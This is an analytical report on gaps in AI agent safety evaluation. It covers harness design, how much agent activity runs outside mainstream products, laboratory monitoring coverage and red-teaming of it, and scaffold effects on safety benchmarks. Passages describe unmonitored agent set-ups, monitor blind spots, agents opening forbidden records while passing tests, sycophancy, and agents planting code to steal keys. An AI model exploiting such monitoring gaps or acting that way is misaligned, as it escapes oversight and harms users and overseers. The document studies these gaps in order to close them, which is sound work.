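# Safety evaluation and the untested long tail of custom AI agents

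## What an agent harness is and what a safety test leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs software that gives it instructions, carries out the actions it proposes and stops when the work is done. Engineers call this software a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. Some harnesses are widely used products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both made mainly for programming. Companies, researchers and hobbyists have written many others for their own purposes, and some of those keep running long after anyone last checked them.

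Developers and outside evaluators test agents for safety and build filters and monitors to watch them in use. If they do most of this work on a few well-known harnesses, they may learn little from a good result about agents that run in all the others. How serious this gap is depends partly on how those other agents work.

### One task through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's Codex handles a small job. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. Before sending the request to the model, Codex puts other text ahead of it: general instructions, a list of the available tools, a message explaining which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and a note of the current folder.

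The model processes all of this and outputs some reasoning and a tool call, here a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The command doesn't run until Codex executes it. Codex then appends the printed file to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next output might be an edit, which Codex applies before appending the result to the prompt. The loop continues until the model outputs an ordinary message instead of a tool call, for instance that it has added the diagram. If the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, the loop starts again with the whole history included.

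The prompt grows at every step, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. The harness therefore also determines what text the model receives late in a long job. A restriction that the user stated early on stays in force only if the shorter version includes it.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that the model can request a tool call, but the harness has to execute it. A dangerous command can therefore fail to run because the model never outputs it or because the harness blocks it.

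An agent harness can stop an action or let it through at several points. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks and logs, and the handling of retries and timeouts. It separates sandboxing from permissions because each can fail without the other. A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files and networks that a process can reach, while permissions determine which actions inside that boundary go ahead without approval. An agent can delete everything in its own folder without leaving the sandbox, and approval rules can't stop a process that has already escaped.

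### The same model in three places

A single company can use one family of models inside several kinds of software. When the insurer Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic, it described thousands of its developers using Claude Code, plans to add Claude models to an internal AI platform open to all staff, and custom agents under development for work such as motor and health claims.

Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code, a mainstream product, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. A programmer sits at a terminal while the agent gathers context, edits files and runs tests to check its work. The programmer approves each action by default and can interrupt at any time. Anthropic maintains the harness and updates it often.

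A claims-handling agent is structured differently. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for spoiled food. (Allianz doesn't name the model behind Nemo, so it is an example of this type of system, not a known use of Claude.) A customer in Adelaide loses AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour power cut and files a claim online. A planner agent starts the workflow. Other agents check her coverage, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout, while another oversees data security. An audit agent then summarises the results for an employee, who decides on the payment. Everything before the employee's review takes less than five minutes.

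The system here might expose a customer's records, or give the employee a misleading summary that the employee accepts. Such failures have little to do with code. The human's role varies a good deal, even within one company. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims in 2025, though it does not describe that system as an agent.

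A hypothetical example of the third place is a script that an employee wrote two years ago to tidy a shared mailbox. Every night it sends new emails to a model and carries out the actions the model returns (file, forward, delete), using a password that gives full access. The employee has since left. The script has no approval step and keeps no log. It might request the model by a general name that the provider always points at its newest release, in which case it now runs a current model even though nobody has changed the script since it was written.

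*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The mailbox script fails the last condition and probably the third, so it would not count as a harness. Macedo's definition is useful for comparing serious products, but it would exclude some of the worst cases of untested risk. For studying that risk, it is better to define a harness as any software between the model and the world, however badly written.

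### What a test result covers

An evaluator tests a set-up, which is one particular combination of model, harness, integrations and permissions. An integration is a connection between an agent and another system, such as a database, mailbox or payment service. Giving the same version of Claude Code write access to a customer database instead of read-only access to a test folder makes it a different set-up.

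A safety tool is anything people use to test, filter or watch agents. The term covers benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), classifiers that flag harmful text, monitors that review an agent's actions, and permission systems. Permission systems are also part of the harness, which is one reason it is hard to replace the harness without affecting safety.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. (The software that runs and scores the tests is also called a harness, or evaluation harness.) In one of its examples, a customer-service agent handles a refund, and automated checks look for a call to a tool that verifies the customer's identity, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation message. If a company's agent instead issued refunds by writing straight to the payments database, the expected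 refund call would never appear, and the same check would fail a correct refund of 50 as well as an excessive one of 5,000.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, give the object of such a test a formal description. They write a harness as

H = (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ)

where A is the set of acting components, T the tools they can call and R the resources in the environment, such as files and records. Π is the policy on who may use which tools and resources, Φ the policy on what information may pass between agents, and Σ the protocol for delegating, confirming and checking work. Given a goal, the harness produces a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of steps, and a final output. A result for one H is strictly a result for that H. Replace the payment tool or loosen Π, and the test has to be argued for again or run again.

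Liu and colleagues also point out that most safety benchmarks score only the final output or the final state, so an agent that opens forbidden records on its way to a correct answer still passes. This affects well-known products as much as obscure ones. Better scoring would fix the problem only for the set-ups that are tested.

### Custom, deprecated and internal agents

Discussions of untested agents tend to conflate custom agents, deprecated agents and internal tools. A custom agent has a harness that the organisation running it built or heavily changed. A deprecated agent still runs on a model, harness or interface that its maker no longer supports or updates. An internal tool is available only to people inside a single organisation. One agent can be all three, as the mailbox script is, but an old release of a mainstream coding product on a forgotten server is deprecated without being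 custom. AllianzGPT, the insurer's staff AI platform, is internal, yet Allianz built it on AWS Quick, another company's product.

Some agents are hard to classify as custom or mainstream. Suppose a team takes the supported version of Codex and adds twenty private plug-ins through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The harness code is unchanged, so the agent is not custom by the definition above. But Codex sandboxes only its own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that outside tools have to enforce their own guardrails. The team can also replace the standing instructions and redirect the product to a different model service. It seems best to class this as a mainstream harness in an unusual set-up, though a test of the standard product does not cover any of the twenty plug-ins.

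Platforms where business customers assemble agents from templates raise the same difficulty. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, describes the resulting agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

A well-maintained claims agent is a borderline case of a deprecated agent if the provider of its model has announced a retirement date but still supports the model. The agent is not deprecated yet, but it will be on that date, even if no one at the insurer changes a line of code. Nemo is a borderline case of an internal tool. Only employees operate it, but the public submits the claims it processes through an online form, so strangers can put text in front of its agents without having an account.

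### Two kinds of long tail

"Long tail" can refer to set-ups or to activity, and the untested share can differ greatly between the two. Suppose there are 1,000 set-ups and two of them carry 90% of all sessions. An evaluator who tests only those two leaves 99.8% of set-ups untested, but only 10% of activity. The same facts can therefore sound alarming or reassuring, depending on which figure is quoted.

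Activity is a better starting point than the number of set-ups for estimating total harm, since a set-up that never runs harms nobody. The number of set-ups still matters because the remaining 10% of activity is spread across 998 of them, so testing a few more adds very little coverage.

Measuring agent activity also requires choosing a unit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled individual tool calls from customers' agents, and warns that this gives extra weight to work with many small steps, such as repeated file edits. An agent that makes one bank transfer a day would hardly show up in such a sample, but it would count for much more if activity were measured by money moved.

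### The argument in four premises

With these terms the worry becomes an argument whose parts can be checked separately:

1. People check safety tools mainly on mainstream deployments, meaning widely used agent products in their supported versions.
2. A material share of agent activity runs elsewhere.
3. Safety results from mainstream deployments do not reliably carry over to other set-ups.
4. Harm per unit of activity is at least as high elsewhere.

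Therefore a good result on mainstream deployments can understate total risk.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Let s be the mainstream share of activity, m the rate of harmful incidents there and t the rate in the tail. The overall rate is then

R = s × m + (1 − s) × t

Suppose there are a million sessions, 90% of them mainstream, and the mainstream sessions produce one incident per 1,000, or 900 in total. If the tail has the same rate, it adds 100 incidents. The mainstream rate then matches the overall rate, although the mainstream count of 900 is lower than the total. If the tail's rate is ten times higher, it adds 1,000 incidents, more than half of the total. If its rate is ten times lower, it adds 10, and the mainstream rate slightly overstates the danger. The "at least as high" in the fourth premise therefore supports only a claim about the total amount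 of harm. The mainstream rate understates the overall rate only if the tail's rate is higher.

How large a share must be to count as "material" also depends on t. To cause as much harm as everything else combined, a tail with 10% of activity would need a harm rate nine times the mainstream rate, and a tail with 1% would need one 99 times as high.

Premise 1 would be false if developers routinely validated their monitors and benchmarks on a broad sample of customers' own agents, or if the organisations running custom agents tested them well themselves. Published evidence of testing is thin even for well-known products. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents specific to the agent, rather than to its underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents in their index, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results. The index excluded company-internal products. These figures describe disclosure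 better than testing, because a company that publishes nothing may still have tested a great deal.

Premise 2 would be false if nearly all activity, measured in whichever unit is relevant to harm, ran in a few supported products. Even a model provider would find this hard to establish. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it sees the activity of customers' own agents as separate tool calls that it cannot reliably join into sessions.

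Premise 3 would be false if safe behaviour came mostly from the model and so carried over when the model was used in a different harness. There is a reasonable case for this, since almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Staufer and colleagues suggest that this concentration could make evaluation simpler. The premise would also be false if harnesses changed behaviour in ways that evaluators could predict and correct for. Capability tests give the premise some initial support, since *How good is your harness?* finds that the choice of harness matters as much as the choice of model on a benchmark of command-line tasks. There is some support from safety research too. Gertler and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a production harness and its instructions could cut one dangerous behaviour more than 100-fold.

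Premise 4 can fail even if the other three hold, because test results that do not carry over to an agent may either overstate or understate its risk. The tail might consist largely of narrow agents that have few powers and leave the final decision to a person. Staufer and colleagues observe that agents for business workflows tend to have a narrower range of actions than other agents. An agent that can only recommend that an employee approve a payout of a few hundred dollars can do much less damage than a coding agent with a command line on a live server, and the coding agent is more likely to be a mainstream product.

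## How much agent activity runs outside mainstream products

The second premise of the argument is that a material share of agent activity runs outside mainstream products. Estimating that share requires choosing a unit of measurement and which body of activity to measure, and the published figures differ on both.

### The same agents in four units

Suppose an insurer's 200 programmers use one mainstream coding agent, and the insurer also has nine custom agents that handle claims and letters. In one day, the programmers start 1,000 sessions, each with 40 tool calls. The custom agents run 3,000 sessions of four tool calls each.

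Engineers measure text in tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. Assume that each step adds 500 tokens to the prompt and that the harness sends the whole prompt back to the model every time, as Codex does. Over a session of n steps, the model then processes

500 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 250 × n × (n + 1)

tokens. That comes to 410,000 for a coding session and 5,000 for a claim. The coding session has ten times as many steps and uses 82 times as many tokens.

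| Unit | Mainstream agent | Custom agents | Custom share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| Tool calls | 40,000 | 12,000 | 23% |
| Tokens processed | 410 million | 15 million | 3.5% |

The insurer could truthfully report any of these shares, and the shares for deployments and tokens also depend on what it counts. Counting each programmer's installation as a separate deployment would cut the custom share from 90% to about 4% (nine out of 209). If the insurer counted only the tokens that the model writes, the custom share would again be 23%, assuming every step produced about the same amount of text. If the custom agents make all the payments, they account for 100% of the money moved.

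The best unit for counting agent activity depends on the harm. Tool calls suit accidents such as deleting a file or sending data to the wrong place, because each call is a chance for one to happen. Sessions are better for wrongly refused claims, which happen once per customer. Tokens mostly track computing cost. Sessions seem the most useful default for incident rates, since a session is roughly one job that somebody wanted done, but often only the organisation running the harness can count them.

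Shares of agent activity also go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices an outside customer would pay. If mainstream use doubled every month across a whole economy while custom agent use stayed level, a custom share of 20% would fall to 11% after one month and 3% after three, even though there would be as many untested custom agents as before.

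### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy offers a rare view of customers' own agents at scale. It draws on data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to Claude. From the API, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents belonging to thousands of customers. Claude then classified each call using the surrounding context, including the agent's standing instructions and the conversation so far.

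Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. The rest were spread across business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and other fields, none of which accounted for more than a few per cent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible.

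Those percentages are fairly reassuring, but in a sample this large they still leave about 8,000 calls that looked irreversible and some 270,000 that showed no sign of human involvement. Human involvement also fell with task complexity, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. Most clusters scored low on risk. The exceptions included agents that retrieved patients' medical records (4.4 for risk) and agents that planted hidden code to steal access keys (6.0). Anthropic believes many of the calls in the second group were security tests. It could not tell whether agents that appeared to trade cryptocurrency were placing real orders.

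The Claude Code data cover whole sessions, so they also show how long the agent works before it stops. The median stretch of work was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Newer users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they were still monitoring the agent.

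A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Nobody can produce the same statistics for custom agents that call the API, because Anthropic sees only their separate calls and can't tell whether a hundred calls are one long job or a hundred short ones. A classifier that examines each call alone can also miss failures that appear only in the sequence, such as when an agent reads a confidential file in one step and publicly posts a summary of it in another.

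Anthropic also knows little about the systems its customers have built. A customer's harness may send every payment the model proposes to an employee for approval, and there may be no sign of this in the request to the model. The figure for safeguards could therefore be too low. The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

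Sampling error hardly matters here, since the margin for the breakdown by field is under half a percentage point. The larger problem is determining which agents the sample represents, especially how well it represents custom ones. Calls from a software company's popular coding product built on Claude would arrive through the same API as calls from a hospital's homemade scheduling agent. The study also analyses API traffic and Claude Code separately, so its percentages do not show how activity divides between them. The 50% of calls outside software engineering does not measure the custom share, because some of those calls may come from widely used products in other fields, and many custom agents write code.

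Such a sample gives busy agents more weight, which is correct for describing calls, but it provides little information about any one small agent. Suppose customers made a billion tool calls during the period, so the sample caught about one in a thousand. A custom agent that made five calls a night for 90 nights would have made 450 calls, with a 64% chance that the sample missed them all. A thousand agents of that size would together contribute about 450 sampled calls, which is proportionate, so the sample can represent the tail as a whole even though it misses most of the agents in it.

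Part of that representation disappears when Anthropic groups the calls into clusters, because its system protects customers' privacy by dropping clusters with too few calls or customers. A task that only two or three companies perform will not appear, however risky it is. The overall percentages may still include those calls, but a reader cannot find out what the agents were doing. Unusual tasks are common in the long tail almost by definition, so the privacy rule removes some of the cases evaluators would most like to examine.

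Anthropic identifies agents by their tool calls, so the simplest agents may be missing from the data. A script that asks Claude to answer "keep" or "delete" in ordinary text, and then deletes emails accordingly, would probably look like a chatbot.

### Coverage inside the laboratories

AI companies can see much more of what their own staff's agents do. Two have published figures for coverage, the share of a specified set of agent activity that a monitor examines.

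OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what users or developers want. The rest, under 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups, and OpenAI said it was working to monitor this traffic too.

The traffic that escaped the monitor came mostly from unusual set-ups, which partly fits the worry about custom agents, but there was very little of it. The 0.1% figure covers only traffic that was both unusual and unmonitored, so the share from all bespoke set-ups could be considerably larger. If bespoke set-ups carried 5% of the traffic and OpenAI had connected nearly all of them to the monitor, the published figure would be the same.

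OpenAI's staff also run agents that reach its models through the Responses API, an interface for software. For the evaluation group METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as it stood on 21 July 2026, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, as was roughly 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents calling the Responses API with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

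These figures don't show that coverage has fallen since March, because the March figure has a different denominator. "Coding traffic" covers coding work done with any tool, including a homemade agent that fixes bugs, while "Codex traffic" covers any use of Codex, including a lawyer's request to compare contracts. Non-coding use of Codex is no longer marginal. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times more output tokens per month across Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 than in November 2025.

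The Responses API figure also excludes weaker models from its denominator, so an old script running on an old model would not count against it. A monitor may not have examined all the traffic that is eligible for monitoring.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures, including one on how well a company oversees its agents. Anthropic reported coverage of 100% for itself for August 2026, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone.

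A coverage figure of 100% is reliable only if the list of places where agents run is complete. If a researcher starts an agent on a machine missing from that list, its actions are left out of both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage stays at 100%. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check its measures. For coverage, the most valuable check would be to search for agents outside the systems that Anthropic already counts.

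Even when the list is complete, a single company-wide percentage can hide lower coverage outside the main product. If a laboratory monitors 99% of activity in its main product and 80% of everything else, its overall coverage is about 97% when the main product carries 90% of activity, but 89.5% when it carries half. The laboratory could raise its overall coverage by moving more routine work into the main product, without connecting any more custom agents to the monitor.

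*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a sensible first recommendation: companies should report the fraction of model outputs they monitor across different types of deployment. To show how much agent activity runs outside mainstream products, a useful breakdown would separate the standard product, modified versions of it, custom agents that call an API, and agents on local machines. Companies would also need to report how much activity each group carries, because 80% coverage of custom agents could leave a small or large share of all agent activity unmonitored.

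The other recommendations concern whether monitoring works. Companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. GovAI wants companies to report what fraction of these transcripts reach a human reviewer, what fraction the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It also wants the transcripts to resemble plausible real attacks, because otherwise the first two figures are not very informative. Coverage is only an upper limit on what monitoring can catch, since a monitor with 100% coverage examines every action but can still miss half of the serious ones.

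monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, take up the same point from the evaluator's side. They list six claims that outside evaluators working within a company should test, and the first is that monitors cover all of its internal deployment contexts.

AI laboratories, however, are a poor guide to the rest of the economy. By June 2026, 98% of OpenAI's employees were using Codex agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*). Johnston and colleagues find a similar shift outside the company, especially in organisations, but adoption there is lower and more uneven. A laboratory can move most of its staff onto a product that it makes, maintains and monitors, whereas an insurer, for example, has to connect agents to its own claims system and may have bought models from several suppliers.

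Even a mainstream product like Codex is used in different ways. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users had adopted skills, which are shareable instructions for complex workflows, and that more than 10% ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Most of this activity probably still counts as mainstream, like the earlier example of Codex with private plug-ins.

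### Teams that build their own

Some of the best evidence on organisations outside the laboratories comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or in pilot trials, and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 survey respondents whose systems had reached one of those stages.

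Seventeen of the 20 teams had built their agents with their own code, which called the model directly. The other three used outside frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for building agents. The teams that wrote their own code said they did so because they needed to connect agents to internal systems that the frameworks did not support, the basic loop was easy enough to write, and some company security policies prohibited the outside libraries.

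The survey results seem different, since 61% of respondents with deployed agents used a framework. LangChain and LangGraph led with 25%. The difference matters less for safety testing, because a team that builds an agent with LangGraph still chooses the tools, writes the instructions and sets the permissions. The result is usually a custom agent under the definition used here, even if some of its components are shared with other agents. Testing those components could be informative, but it would not cover the team's own choices.

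Pan and colleagues studied people who build agents, so their figure of 17 out of 20 describes how builders work and doesn't show that 85% of all agents are custom. A company whose 5,000 employees all use Claude Code and have built nothing would not be in the study. The figure therefore leaves out most of the mainstream activity that belongs in the denominator.

The group of builders is also small and unusual. The researchers began with teams in their professional network at large technology companies, then widened the search. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and company policy influenced who could agree to an interview. In a simple random sample, 17 out of 20 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 97%, but this sample was not random. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

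About 43% of the surveyed systems served hundreds of users, while 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million people a day. A custom agent with a million daily users is not part of the long tail, because so much activity runs through one set-up. It would be worth testing individually, and someone outside the company could probably find it. Systems with a few hundred users are harder to reach. Just over half of the surveyed agents mainly served the organisation's own employees, so outsiders may never come across them.

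The study also helps explain why measuring agent activity in different units gives such different impressions. About 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Agents with such short runs make up a larger share of sessions than of tool calls, and a still smaller share of tokens, as in the insurer example. Respondents, who could choose more than one field, named finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%) almost as often as technology (48%), whereas software engineering alone accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's tool calls. Part of this contrast probably arises because coding agents make so many calls, although the two studies also cover different populations.

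Custom agents do get some checks. About 74% of survey respondents who answered the question relied on people to evaluate their agents, and several of the interviewed teams let agents only read data or suggest actions. But 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark, and interviewees said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. These teams were mostly checking whether the agent did its job well, so an agent that completed every claim correctly while exposing customers' records could pass.

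Pan and colleagues also found that agents can become outdated because teams tune their instructions, harness and tests to a particular model's behaviour. A newer model can then break a workflow that used to work, so some teams keep the old model running beside the new one. Such an agent becomes deprecated if the provider withdraws support for the old model before the team has moved the workflow. The study does not measure how often this happens or estimate what share of agent activity comes from deprecated agents.

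### Agents missing from the counts

Surveys of builders miss agents whose owners don't report them. An employee who connects a model to a mailbox may not think of the result as an agent, and is unlikely to attend the summits and online courses where Pan and colleagues recruited respondents.

IT managers can't count agents they don't know about, so a manager who says that 30% of the company's agents are unregistered is guessing. Survey answers like this deserve even more caution when the survey comes from a vendor that sells software for finding such agents. Methods that don't start from a list of agents can give better estimates, but they have their own problems.

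If the mailbox agent calls Claude through the public API, Anthropic, as the model provider, receives its requests even if the employer's IT department has never heard of the agent. Anthropic can count these requests but does not know that they are unauthorised. The employer could recognise that, but only if it knew about the agent. Neither has enough information alone to work out what share of activity comes from unregistered agents.

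Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. When a company self-hosts such a model, running it on its own computers, the requests never reach the model's developer or appear in any provider's data. The developer therefore cannot tell that the company's agent exists, even if the company's IT staff know all about it.

Three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models. Some had workloads so large that paying per request would have been too expensive. One of these ran a model it had adapted for infrastructure maintenance on graphics processors its company already owned. Regulation required others to keep sensitive data in-house. If these reasons are typical, provider data leave out agents that make unusually many calls or handle unusually sensitive information. Three teams are too few to support an estimate, but their reasons justify looking further.

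A self-hosted agent is not necessarily custom. A team can run a supported version of a mainstream harness with a downloaded model. Such an agent counts as mainstream if the product supports that setup, but the model developer's figures still don't include its activity.

### How large the share could be

In laboratories' internal coding work, the unmonitored share can be well under 1%, although monitored custom agents may account for considerably more. Organisations that build agents for production have probably built most of them with custom harnesses. Neither result gives the share of all agent activity that runs outside mainstream products.

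A rough calculation shows what is missing. Let a be the share of a provider's agent tool calls that arrive through its API instead of its own products, and let c be the share of those API calls that come from custom agents. If the provider's own products are all mainstream, the custom share of its traffic is

a × c

Custom agents make 5% of the calls if *a* is 20% and *c* is 25%, and 56% if *a* is 70% and *c* is 80%. These inputs are guesses, and nothing in the Anthropic study or in Pan and colleagues' survey rules out either pair. Self-hosted agents and deprecated versions of mainstream products would add to these figures.

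A working range for custom agents' share of tool calls is therefore about 5% to somewhat over half, with no good reason to prefer the middle. Their share of sessions is probably higher and their share of tokens lower, because their runs tend to be short. If they make 5% of tool calls, they would need 19 times the mainstream incident rate to cause as much harm as mainstream products do. If they make somewhat over half, a rate slightly below the mainstream one would be enough.

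Providers could narrow the range without inspecting customers' harnesses. Anthropic can already distinguish Claude Code requests from other API traffic, so it could publish *a* for tool calls and tokens every few months. Estimating *c* is harder, but a provider could start by identifying which of its largest customers sell a widely used agent product, then report how much of the remaining traffic it cannot classify.

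## Whether a model's safe behaviour carries over to another harness

The third premise is that safety results from mainstream deployments do not reliably carry over to other set-ups. It covers both the accuracy of monitors and filters and the model's own behaviour, such as whether it refuses a harmful request or ignores malicious instructions hidden in a file. Researchers can test whether the model's behaviour carries over by keeping the model and the tasks fixed and changing only the harness.

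### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. Six models each answered 2,617 questions in four set-ups. In the baseline, the question went straight to the model. Another set-up used ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The only tools here were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text. In the critic set-up, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could then revise it once. The last set-up used map-reduce, in which one call breaks the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

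The questions came from standard benchmarks for social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it) and refusals. The refusal benchmark penalises a model both for helping with harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers, after excluding empty answers, 2,000 from the wrong model and a few other faulty records.

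In the baseline, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered that by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating two set-ups as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, but map-reduce still lowered the safe share by 5.6 points when that model was excluded.

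Each of these averages combines quite different effects. Map-reduce lowered scores on misconceptions by 19.3 points but raised scores on refusals by 8.4. The critic had a small average effect, but it reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the bias questions that come with a passage containing the answer.

The critic's instructions told it to look for bias, among other faults, and a follow-up experiment suggests that this kind of wording affects accuracy. Gringras ran three chains of four model calls that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, accuracy on bias questions changed by less than 4 points for every model. With forceful instructions to check for bias, it fell for all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points, and the models more often wrongly replied that a passage did not settle the question. Two custom agents with the same structure could therefore behave quite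 differently if their builders wrote different instructions.

### Harnesses that change the question

Much of the damage from map-reduce seems to have come from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and models usually left out the options when they split a question into sub-questions. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option markers in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls. The workers were answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to fit their replies to the original options.

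Changing a question's format can change a model's score even without an unusual harness. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended versions raised scores by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on misconceptions and 19.6 on sycophancy, and lowered them by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. The scoring also differed: a program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open-ended ones. These differences come from how the same model was measured, so a harness that changes the format can appear safer or more dangerous for that reason alone.

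To estimate how much of the map-reduce loss came from the missing options, Gringras added them back to every worker call and reran 200 bias and misconception questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama 4, which had lost less, recovered none of it.

Scoring errors can also look like harness effects. In a small test of production frameworks, Gringras at first found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions about AI. The scoring program had counted the word "I" in long replies as a choice of option I. Fixing the error reduced the gap to 15 points.

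The map-reduce result may be mostly an artefact of the multiple-choice format. Insurance customers don't submit claims that way, so there is good reason not to expect a 7.3-point loss in a real claims agent. But the harness did drop part of the task before it reached the workers, and a real agent could drop something more important, such as an instruction not to open a customer's medical records. Testing the model on its own would not reveal this.

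Knowing that an agent uses map-reduce is not enough to predict the loss, either. LangChain's version passes the original question to every worker. On 50 bias questions with the same model, it lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28.

### How a 0.5% effect can hide large changes

Gringras also found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in safety, while the choice of harness explained only 0.5%. This might suggest that evaluators can ignore the harness.

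The figure is small partly because each answer counts as either safe (1) or unsafe (0), so most of the variation is between individual answers. About 74% of all answers were safe, which gives a total variance of

0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19

The safe rates in the four set-ups were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. The variance among those four numbers is about 0.0009, and

0.0009 / 0.19 ≈ 0.5%

A drop of 7.3 points in one of the four set-ups accounts for about 0.5% of the variation. Even if map-reduce had lowered the safe rate by 20 points, the harness would have explained only about 3%.

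The other reason is that opposite changes cancel out. The sycophancy questions show this most clearly. (They cover five models, because the answers from the wrong model were meant to be Gemini 3 Pro's.)

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
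| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

A company running Llama 4 would conclude that map-reduce makes its agent much less sycophantic, while one running Opus would conclude the opposite. The average change of 0.4 points predicts neither result well.

The 0.5% covers only the average shift that each harness causes across all models and benchmarks. Shifts that depend on the benchmark account for another 1.5%, those that depend on the model for 0.5%, and those that depend on both for about 0.8%. Together these come to only about 3% because individual answers vary so much.

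Gringras suggests a reason for the opposite changes. When the models split up the sycophancy questions, they sometimes copied the user's political leanings, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for about half of the questions and Llama 4 for about a quarter. Final answers were sycophantic 75% of the time when the sub-questions included these details and 60% when they didn't. This analysis was exploratory and can't establish the cause, but it illustrates how a harness's effect could depend on the model, since the model writes much of the text that passes through the harness.

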